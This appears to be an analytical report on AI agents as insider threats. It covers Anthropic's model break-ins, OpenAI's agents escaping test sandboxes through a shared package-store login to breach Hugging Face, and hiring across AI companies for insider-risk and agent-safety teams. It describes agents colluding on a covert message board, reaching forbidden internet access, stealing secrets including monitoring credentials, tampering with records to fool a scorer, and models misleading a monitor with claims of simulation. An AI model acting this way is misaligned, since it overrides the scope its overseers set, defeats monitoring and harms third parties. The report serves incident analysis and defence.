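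*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August report. Mowshowitz summarises it as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

A company could accept all of Anthropic's ratings and still have good reason to restrict its agents' access, because the ratings leave out many risks that matter to a security team. They concern catastrophe, so they might hardly change if an agent leaked a valuable training recipe to a competitor. The February report also excluded cases in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role, and these include most cases of compromised agents.

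### Does it matter whether an agent means harm?

"Adversary" may be the wrong word. One of Shlegeris's commenters called AI a tool, the next step in automation after scripts and macros. Much of the evidence also points to excessive zeal. Google DeepMind plans for its internal agents as potential insider threats, but most of the behaviour its monitoring flagged came from overzealous or mistaken agents rather than malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. NDTV reported that Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails in tests while trying to complete its tasks.

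Anthropic's account of the four break-ins is similar. The company found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

An agent's motive makes little difference when a company decides what the agent may access. Blocking a network connection stops both reckless and hostile agents. Anthropic's definition of sabotage also covers damage a model does by accident.

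Motive matters more for detection, because an agent that isn't hiding anything leaves a fairly reliable record. Anthropic found the break-ins months later by searching old transcripts. The same search would reveal less about a hostile agent, which might behave well whenever it expected someone to look. But an agent can also mislead its overseers without intending to. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

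The remedy can depend on motive too. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. That suggests clearer instructions would help with this kind of agent, though they would do little to stop one determined to cause harm. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, as making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

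An agent can also act against the people overseeing it simply because it is strongly motivated to succeed at a task. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic had not trained it to be hostile to its developer. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

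Investigators may not know at first which kind of agent they face. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. A security team that waited to establish the agent's motive would have left its access in place for those six weeks.

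## What went wrong inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs as they happened, whereas Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins by reviewing old transcripts. The signs began about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. At least three times, someone at OpenAI noticed part of the problem, but each time the work continued or soon restarted.

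The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and switched off some safeguards so that the models would show their full ability. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a shared store of software packages that it ran inside its research environment, and they escaped the sandboxes through it.

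According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

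### What a team saw in late May

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. Staff mistakes had made some training tasks impossible. *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Eastland's report on a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference, describes one case in which OpenAI's team forgot to upload a required file. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board among agents that should have been working alone.

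OpenAI had given them all the same login to Artifactory, so they didn't have to hack anything to do this. Like many insider cases, the affair started with the misuse of legitimate access, when they used the login for something nobody had planned.

By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May. It would be safer to say that one team knew, since OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the next serious incident were unaware of the board.

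Passing the observation on might have closed a gap in the network. It might also have prompted a pause in late May, which could have led to a better-behaved model. The research model was in training during May and June, while the agents had both the board and the internet connection. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs that produced the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. The training sometimes rewarded them for it.

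### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

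OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have expected agents taking a hacking test to produce signs of hacking, and so taken this alert less seriously than they would have elsewhere. They also seem to have missed the administrator access, which the agents kept using until 4 July. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told them about the internet access that the other team had seen a month earlier. If they had known about it, they would have had much more reason to treat the scanning as part of a pattern.

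### The incident of 5 July and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a new copy of the service. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

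As a response to a software flaw, this was quick and fairly thorough. The rebuild also incidentally erased the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know the board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. This is odd, because responders had identified the board on 27 June. Either their finding didn't reach those leaders in the following eight days, or it reached them in a form they didn't notice or understand.

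Responders also repaired the service without dealing with the agents that had attacked it. OpenAI started new runs with the same research model and the same kind of task. If an employee had secretly created an administrator account, few companies would just delete the account and let the employee return to work two days later. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

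### The alert of 19 July and the disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, not yet knowing that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI found out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

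OpenAI's own systems were by then under attack too. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. This part of the affair most resembles an ordinary insider attack, since the agents attacked the company that was running them.

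OpenAI connected the two incidents almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same intrusion, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

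OpenAI noticed the intrusion nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. That was much faster than the three months it took to notice one of Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. Shutting down the model also took time. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

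### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But when two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning, they found that the agents could already generate the answer to any task within hours of setting up the new board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to find a way to fool it.

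The agents were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test did not check, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees that the agents did not improve their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the board in the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's work on cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. One agent stopped over this concern, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the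 scorer, not people.

This is close to the recklessness Anthropic found in its own models, except that OpenAI's agents worked together. They divided the work, shared stolen credentials and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. A security team that looked at each agent separately would have missed much of this.

#### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI puts much of the blame on the test's hardest tasks. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

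Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Since OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to all but 22 per cent of the tasks, either that estimate is too high or the models solved some tasks in unintended ways.

The agents rarely gave up on an impossible assignment, whereas a person would usually go back and say it couldn't be done. OpenAI also let some of them reason for far longer than its commercial products can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and join in. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That seems a sensible correction, since the system had mostly rewarded finishing.

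Training had also taught the agents some bad habits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks this led them to improvise their own channels when the tool was unavailable. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the research model.

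### Why nobody stopped them

OpenAI already had a system that might have caught the agents, called chain-of-thought monitoring. It uses software to read the reasoning a model writes while it works and to flag signs of deception or attempts to get around security. Before the incident, OpenAI used it on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

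OpenAI says it reduced safeguards because the tests were meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off filters that would make a model refuse to hack, but a much weaker reason to leave the tests unmonitored, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. Monitoring was most needed in the tests where models had the fewest restrictions.

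The shared Artifactory login was a more conventional weakness. Under least privilege, each agent would have had its own narrow permissions, and responders could have traced and revoked those permissions one at a time. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. When it disclosed six further incidents in September, it blamed both insufficient security controls and models that had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

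OpenAI also accepts that it handled the warnings poorly. In its technical report it says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it says they "should" have. The second wording is an admission of a failure of judgement, and it fits the events of June and July better.

One explanation for that failure is that the problem didn't clearly belong to any one department. OpenAI says behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later understood it as the result of misaligned behaviour. The responders on 5 July had similarly treated a takeover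 of Artifactory as a flaw in Artifactory, when it was also evidence about the model. OpenAI has since set out clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

#### Would monitoring have made a difference?

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity to test a newer version, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

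Both figures are OpenAI's judgements, made in hindsight, about its own product. OpenAI used what it learned during its investigation to improve how its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour, so a replay of the same events is an easy test. The 30-minute figure also depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about three days before the first breach, so the replay probably measures from a later event.

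An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the security tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. In July, more than a day's notice would have given the people on call plenty of time to stop the agents, but only if they had decided differently from their colleagues two weeks earlier.

Some evidence from real use is better. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a retrospective review that OpenAI reported the same month found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

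### What OpenAI has not explained

The outside investigation can't establish who knew what inside the company. OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the agents' activity in May, their attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the adequacy of the company's safeguards and its own investigation. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. So the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

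The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work, even on the agents' behaviour. They had six days on site and far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

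Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The lack of employee reasoning is the more serious omission for anyone trying to learn from the response. OpenAI published some of the models' words in its summary, but it has not said why the on-call staff let the test continue, who approved the restart, or what information those people had when they decided.

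Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out another gap, the exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill it by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness in the target program, which makes it hard to blame a vague prompt.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes harsher criticism from Jake Williams, one of the research firm's experts. He says OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still failed to add monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". The July response did include new restrictions on Artifactory, so the team didn't ignore the danger. But the criticism of the monitoring is hard to answer, because OpenAI was using a suitable tool elsewhere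 in the company.

Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues.

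The employees are anonymous, and the Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, has described the emails without publishing them in full. If the account is right, better escalation is only part of the remedy. OpenAI's own version is mostly about information that failed to reach the right people, but in the Times's account a warning about the weakness did reach senior people, who put the release schedule first. The warning was general and may not have covered the message board, but acting on it would have meant monitoring tests like these.

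More may come out, as the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Two people who could explain some of the gaps no longer work there. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that two of the three safety team members OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worked on the investigation. The company has not linked the dismissals to the investigation.

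## Which teams do this work, and whom do they hire?

OpenAI says that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security. Judging by its job postings, at least seven of its teams in four departments handle some part of the risk from insiders and AI agents. Developers rarely publish organisation charts, so job postings are the most detailed public guide to who does this work. Most give the team's purpose, the experience it wants and the pay. They are also advertisements, and many are undated.

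### OpenAI's security department

The engineers who look for human insiders work in detection and response. They write and adjust the rules for which activity raises an alert, and they give technical evidence to HR, lawyers and other investigators. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* covers threats ranging from misuse of access and theft of intellectual property to "novel risks emerging within AI infrastructure". That last phrase might include AI agents, but OpenAI doesn't mention them.

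OpenAI's Threat Intelligence investigators track skilled outside hackers who try to break into the company or use its models to attack others, according to OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*. Their work also matters for insider risk, because an outside group may recruit an employee or hijack an agent. The investigators who know the group's habits would then need to work with the people watching the employee.

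A third team, Agent Security, designs the limits that agents run under. According to OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, its engineers isolate agents from other systems, control their identities and network connections, and strengthen the systems that monitor them. The Artifactory login that agents shared before the Hugging Face intrusion was an identity problem, but it isn't clear whether the team had any say over the research environment.

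OpenAI also wants investigators for cases that cross these boundaries. Its *Senior Global Security Investigator* post, from February 2026, is for someone to run investigations that can last for months and may involve employees, outside attackers or suppliers. The evidence includes computer logs, building access records and interviews. The alleged bugging of the conference room later that year was such a case, since it involved a physical device, camera footage and chatbot records. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* post covers leaks, theft and tampering around unreleased hardware, where the insider may well work for a supplier or a shipping company.

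### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which plans for extremely severe AI threats, is part of Safety Systems (*Researcher, Preparedness*), outside the security department. In December 2025 the company was looking for someone to lead this work at a salary of about $550,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025).

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI's Preparedness team advertised two security jobs with identical pay. One of them, *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026), is for a researcher to help the company prepare for threats from "advanced AI agent insiders". The researcher identifies ways that capable future agents could compromise OpenAI from within, designs controls, and tests them with agents and staged break-ins. The job focuses on controls that take a long time to build. This makes sense because a company can revoke a password in a minute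 but might need a year to redesign its research network. It therefore has to start before any agent seems dangerous enough to justify the cost.

The role in OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) is to defend the company's AI agents against insiders, other powerful AI agents and "Advanced Persistent Threats", which are skilled and patient hacking groups, usually backed by a state. As agents take over more of OpenAI's coding and research, an attacker who compromised them could reach many other parts of the company. One agent could also attack another, for example by tricking it into handing over its credentials. The lead also considers how attackers could compromise the automated security systems that are supposed to catch them.

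The first job is mainly about misaligned agents and the second about compromised ones. OpenAI requires the researcher to have deep technical knowledge of security and of infrastructure such as operating systems and cloud services. It wants the lead to have "worked with" state-backed hackers or similar groups, which presumably means having investigated them or served in a government's own hacking unit.

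In mid-May, OpenAI advertised for someone to think about future agents. Agents in training had started leaving one another notes in Artifactory a week earlier, and a week after the posting an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Part of the company had evidently identified the right problem while it was already happening elsewhere in the company, but anyone hired through the posting would probably have arrived too late to affect what happened in July.

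Preparedness may since have widened its remit. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, from mid-2026, describes the team as tracking models' "misalignment propensities" as well as their capabilities, whereas the two May postings mention only capabilities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control*, which was open in July, still used the older wording, which makes it less clear that the change was a reaction to the summer's incidents.

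Two other teams build tools that supervise agents from day to day. The Agent Safety team, also in Safety Systems, develops controls such as having one agent review another's actions, and measures the harmful actions these controls miss and the harmless ones they block. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* describes a security background as welcome but not required. Alignment Oversight, in a separate Alignment department, also monitors agents' actions and studies how to use what it finds to train better models.

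OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* and Agent Safety job postings both describe monitoring Codex, the company's coding agent, as their own team's recent work, in very similar words. The first was online in June and the second in September, so the work may have moved between departments over the summer, or the two teams may share it.

OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* job sounds like an insider investigator for AI. The investigator looks for models that act with unexpected independence, and distinguishes ordinary work from warning signs such as finding ways around restrictions. But the job belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, a department that mostly looks for misuse of OpenAI's products, and the investigator searches for patterns "across our platform". This suggests the job is more about customers' agents than those working inside the company.

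### Anthropic

Anthropic's Insider Risk Team deals with human insiders. An investigator sorts through alerts, reads logs, interviews employees and runs cases from start to finish, working with IT, detection and response, lawyers and HR. The team also watches for outsiders who target staff, which makes sense if the most dangerous insiders are those whom foreign states recruit. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* mentions the company's own AI only as a tool that investigators use to work faster.

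A software engineer in another group, Detection Platform Engineering, builds the team's tools. According to Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform (Insider Risk)*, the engineer turns investigators' requests into detection rules, makes sure the company's systems record enough activity, and runs the controls that stop sensitive files from leaving the company.

Responsibility for the models is more scattered. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for job candidates hosted outside the company's own website, assigns agents' access to a team called Identity and Secrets. That team also manages access to the model weights, customer data and training datasets. When the guide was written, the team was building a single system to control access for all of Anthropic's staff and adapting it for agents that work alone for hours, which the guide calls "a new class of identity".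 A team called i3 (incident response, investigations and intelligence) handles incidents ranging from outside attacks to insider threats.

Other teams monitor what the models do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, AI Observability* is a job on a "small and growing" team that builds AI-based monitoring for training and deployment. Engineers on the Safeguards team also build systems to detect unwanted model behaviour, but the monitoring Anthropic describes for them is aimed at businesses that use its models.

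If an Anthropic engineer used an agent to collect confidential files, the Insider Risk Team would be the obvious team to investigate. If the agent collected them on its own, the postings don't make clear which team would investigate. The i3 team seems most likely, since its remit covers insider threats at every level of the company's technology.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has assigned the problem of misaligned agents to its safety researchers. Its Loss of Control team, part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, advertised in June 2026 for an engineer to help Google prepare to use "potentially misaligned AI systems" internally. The team builds monitors for agents' reasoning and behaviour, plans how to respond to what they find, and tests its own controls by attacking them. In Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), the team says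 that control can't replace alignment as AI becomes much more advanced, but that it is important while people can still monitor AI effectively.

In *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, and Four Flynn, who leads security, compare an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Shah told Fortune (2026) that his team borrows a lot from how security departments handle malicious employees, but that AI is "systematically different from humans".

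Another group, the Agentic Red Team, attacks agents to find their weaknesses. It leaves conventional infrastructure to Google's staff, according to Google DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team*. Google DeepMind can specialise because its parent company already has a security department, which would presumably also handle another case like Linwei Ding's. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to rely on, so they have to build both kinds of team themselves.

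Meta's insider team reflects the company's history as a social network. The job advert *Security Engineer Investigator, Insider Trust* (2025) puts misuse of users' data first among the team's cases, ahead of intellectual property theft and leaks. The team is part of Meta Security and offered the investigator $147,000 to $208,000. A companion role, *Security Detection Engineer, Insider Trust*, is for someone who can query large databases and, ideally, spot unusual patterns in them.

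In June 2026 Meta hired much of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes AI security tools for businesses. Three founders and other members of their team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) says Meta wanted to strengthen its security work on agents, which could mean the agents Meta sells, the ones its staff use, or both. The new hires work in the AI laboratory, while the insider team works in the security department.

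xAI appears to have started later or with less. In an undated posting, xAI sought an information security leader to build the whole function from the ground up, with an insider threat programme as one item on a list that also included preventing data loss. Because the posting has no date, it can't show whether xAI had such a programme when Xuechen Li allegedly copied its files. In 2026 xAI offered a detection and response engineer between $180,000 and $440,000, a range so wide that it says little about the level of person the company expected to hire.

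### Experience and pay

The table compares the main jobs for which the companies published full details. Pay is annual base salary in US dollars, before equity and bonuses.

| Company | Role | Adversary | Department or team | Minimum experience | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Insider threat engineer | Insiders; "novel risks" in AI infrastructure | Security | 5 years | $266,000–385,000 |
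| OpenAI | Threat investigator | Outside hackers; people misusing models | Security | None given | $230,000–385,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent security engineer | Risks that agents introduce | Security | None given | $266,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Senior global investigator | Employees, outsiders, suppliers | Security | 8 years | $230,400–500,000 |
| OpenAI | Abuse investigator | Models acting autonomously | Intelligence and Investigations | 6 years | $288,000–320,000 |
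| OpenAI | Agentic threats researcher | AI agent insiders | Safety Systems | None given | $293,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI | Coding agents security lead | Insiders, state-backed hackers, AI agents | Safety Systems | None given | $293,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | Agents taking harmful actions | Safety Systems | None given | $380,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Insider risk investigator | Insiders; outsiders who target staff | Insider Risk | 5–8 years | $245,000–305,000 |
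| Anthropic | Insider risk software engineer | Insiders | Detection Platform Engineering | 5 years | $320,000–405,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control engineer | Misaligned agents | AGI Safety and Alignment | 5 years | $174,000–253,000 |

Pay comparisons are more reliable within a company than between companies, because the value of equity can differ greatly between companies and Google DeepMind adds a 15 per cent target bonus. At Anthropic, the lowest-paid engineer building tools for the Insider Risk Team would earn $15,000 more than the highest-paid investigator using them. This probably reflects the market rate for software engineers and needn't mean that Anthropic values investigators less. But it makes hiring another investigator cheaper than hiring someone who could automate part of the investigator's work.

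OpenAI's figures are less clear. The pay ranges for its senior investigator and agent safety researcher both reach $500,000, but the investigator's range combines several pay bands and starts $150,000 lower.

### Investigators and engineers

An investigation usually starts with an alert or a tip that names an employee. The investigator reads the logs to establish what happened, checks public sources, and interviews the employee and colleagues. The investigator then has to persuade lawyers and personnel staff, who didn't see the events and may not be technical. Anthropic therefore wants three to five years of experience in investigative interviewing as well as the ability to analyse logs, and hopes for "equal comfort" with both.

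An engineer who models threats from agents tries to prevent incidents, and may have no suspect or past incident to investigate. The engineer starts with what an agent can reach and works out how it could get from there to something valuable. The engineer then designs a control to close that route and attacks the control to see if it holds.

Few of the skills an investigator uses on people transfer directly to agents. An agent has no body language to read and no employment contract to be reminded of. It can answer questions, but Anthropic has already had to withdraw strong claims about what its models believed because it had based them on what the models wrote. The nearest equivalent to an interview is reading transcripts of the agent's work. There may be many thousands of these, so OpenAI expects its abuse investigator to know programming and database tools.

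Agent engineers could use investigators' habit of doubting a plausible explanation until independent evidence confirms it. One type of monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, which an experienced fraud investigator would have wanted to check.

The two groups also need each other when a person and an agent are both involved. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to learn about OpenAI's meeting rooms. In a case like this, an engineer might see only a tool working as designed, while an investigator needs to know what the tool could access and whether it provided the information at the employee's direction or unprompted.

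#### Security people or AI people?

Companies differ on whether to require expertise in security or in AI. For its agent-insider post, OpenAI requires deep security knowledge and treats familiarity with AI systems as a bonus. The Agent Security team has similar requirements. Google DeepMind instead requires experience in frontier AI research and development, and prefers but does not require experience in detection and response.

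80,000 Hours supports OpenAI's choice. It argues that security specialists can learn the AI they need on the job, mostly by teaching themselves, whereas AI specialists would need time and practice to learn to think like attackers, and the problems are too urgent to wait for that. It adds that AI safety leaders with little security experience sometimes don't notice when an idea of theirs already exists in ordinary cyber security. The argument seems right for access controls and isolation, where the methods are decades old, but it is less convincing for monitoring a model's reasoning, which requires understanding how training can change what the model writes.

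Even the leading companies have few people with both kinds of expertise, according to 80,000 Hours, and the field has far more junior people than senior ones. Google DeepMind's requirement makes its search even harder, because only a few companies in the world could have given a candidate that experience.

### From leakers to agents, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, OpenAI began advertising for an insider risk investigator in Corporate Security, which protected the company's people, premises and other assets. The job paid $225,000 to $275,000. OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* called for at least three years of experience and described the role as part of the company's "commitment to the White House". The duties were conventional: looking for suspicious activity, working with the legal and personnel departments, training staff and helping to stop data from leaving the company.

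MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* treated the investigator job as a reaction to frequent leaks about OpenAI's unreleased work. OpenAI's own term, "internal security threats", was broader but surely included leaks. The company was not yet looking for anyone to investigate AI agents, which were hardly capable enough then to need it.

Over the following year the role split and became more senior. A later copy of OpenAI's job advert placed it under the main Security team, either because the company had reorganised or because it had rewritten the advert's introduction. In August 2024 OpenAI advertised for a *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*, with nearly the same duties apart from staff training. By September it also wanted an investigator to research insider risk from public sources and write analytical reports.

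By January 2025, the listing for OpenAI's main job, *Insider Risk Investigator*, required five years of experience and no longer mentioned the White House. The job now included research from public sources and briefings for senior management. OpenAI also renamed the technical job *Insider Risk Detection Engineer*, though its description still used the word "investigator". The new title matches the later split between people who investigate cases and people who build the systems that detect them.

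In February 2026, OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with eight years of experience and a US security clearance, or the willingness and eligibility to get one. Because the post was more senior, the increase from three years to eight overstates how much the standard rose for ordinary investigators. But the work had grown from anomalies in employees' activity to long cases that could involve foreign powers and suppliers. Even this posting listed only people and organisations as possible threats.

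OpenAI began hiring for the threat of AI agents as insiders three months later, in a different department. It created new jobs for this work and left the investigators' job description mostly unchanged. This makes practical sense, because few people who can interview a suspected leaker could also redesign a cloud network. The drawback is that the knowledge about insiders built up since 2024 is in Security, while the people planning for AI insiders work in Safety Systems. OpenAI has at least anticipated the need to connect the two, since the Preparedness lead has to work with Security.

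Anthropic, by contrast, lowered its experience requirements for investigators. An earlier version of its posting, *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, required at least eight years of experience, five of them in interviewing. A later version required five to eight years, with three to five in interviewing, for the same salary. It also put sorting alerts at the top of the list of duties. Better detection tools may have been producing more routine work, which doesn't require a long career in counterintelligence, or Anthropic may not have found enough people who met the original standard.

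The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* job ad adds a requirement for at least a year or two in the private sector. Perhaps Anthropic added this because many applicants came from government and had never worked in a company, where an investigator can't rely on a badge or a warrant. The locations also changed, from San Francisco, New York and Seattle in earlier versions to Boston, New York and Washington.

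### What job postings cannot show

Job postings show what a company wanted at one moment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* (2026) reports on a study of about 1,080 vacancies at the two companies, which treats each vacancy as a budget decision and so as a sign of strategy. The study found Anthropic concentrating on research, security and model behaviour, and OpenAI on computing infrastructure, government work, developer tools, and trust and safety. This is a reasonable guide to priorities, but Pierguido Iezzi, who worked on the study, says the method can't be applied as rigorously to other developers because they publish their vacancies so differently.

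Even the number of vacancies is uncertain. OpenAI's careers page listed 818 in June, while the study counted roughly 670 at the company in July. OpenAI may have filled or closed some in between, or the researchers may have counted differently.

Vacancies are also a poor guide to the size of a team. A company with a full team has no reason to advertise, so a lack of postings at Google DeepMind or xAI might mean either that nobody does the work or that the team is already full. One posting can lead to several hires. Anthropic takes applications for its investigator job on a rolling basis with no deadline, and it could be looking for one person or several.

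It is also unclear whether anyone got these jobs, and if so, who. By June 2026 the link to OpenAI's agent-insider listing led only to the company's general list of vacancies. OpenAI might have hired someone within a month, dropped the role or moved the page. Meta's investigator listing and OpenAI's detection engineer listing have both closed, with no indication of whether anyone was hired.

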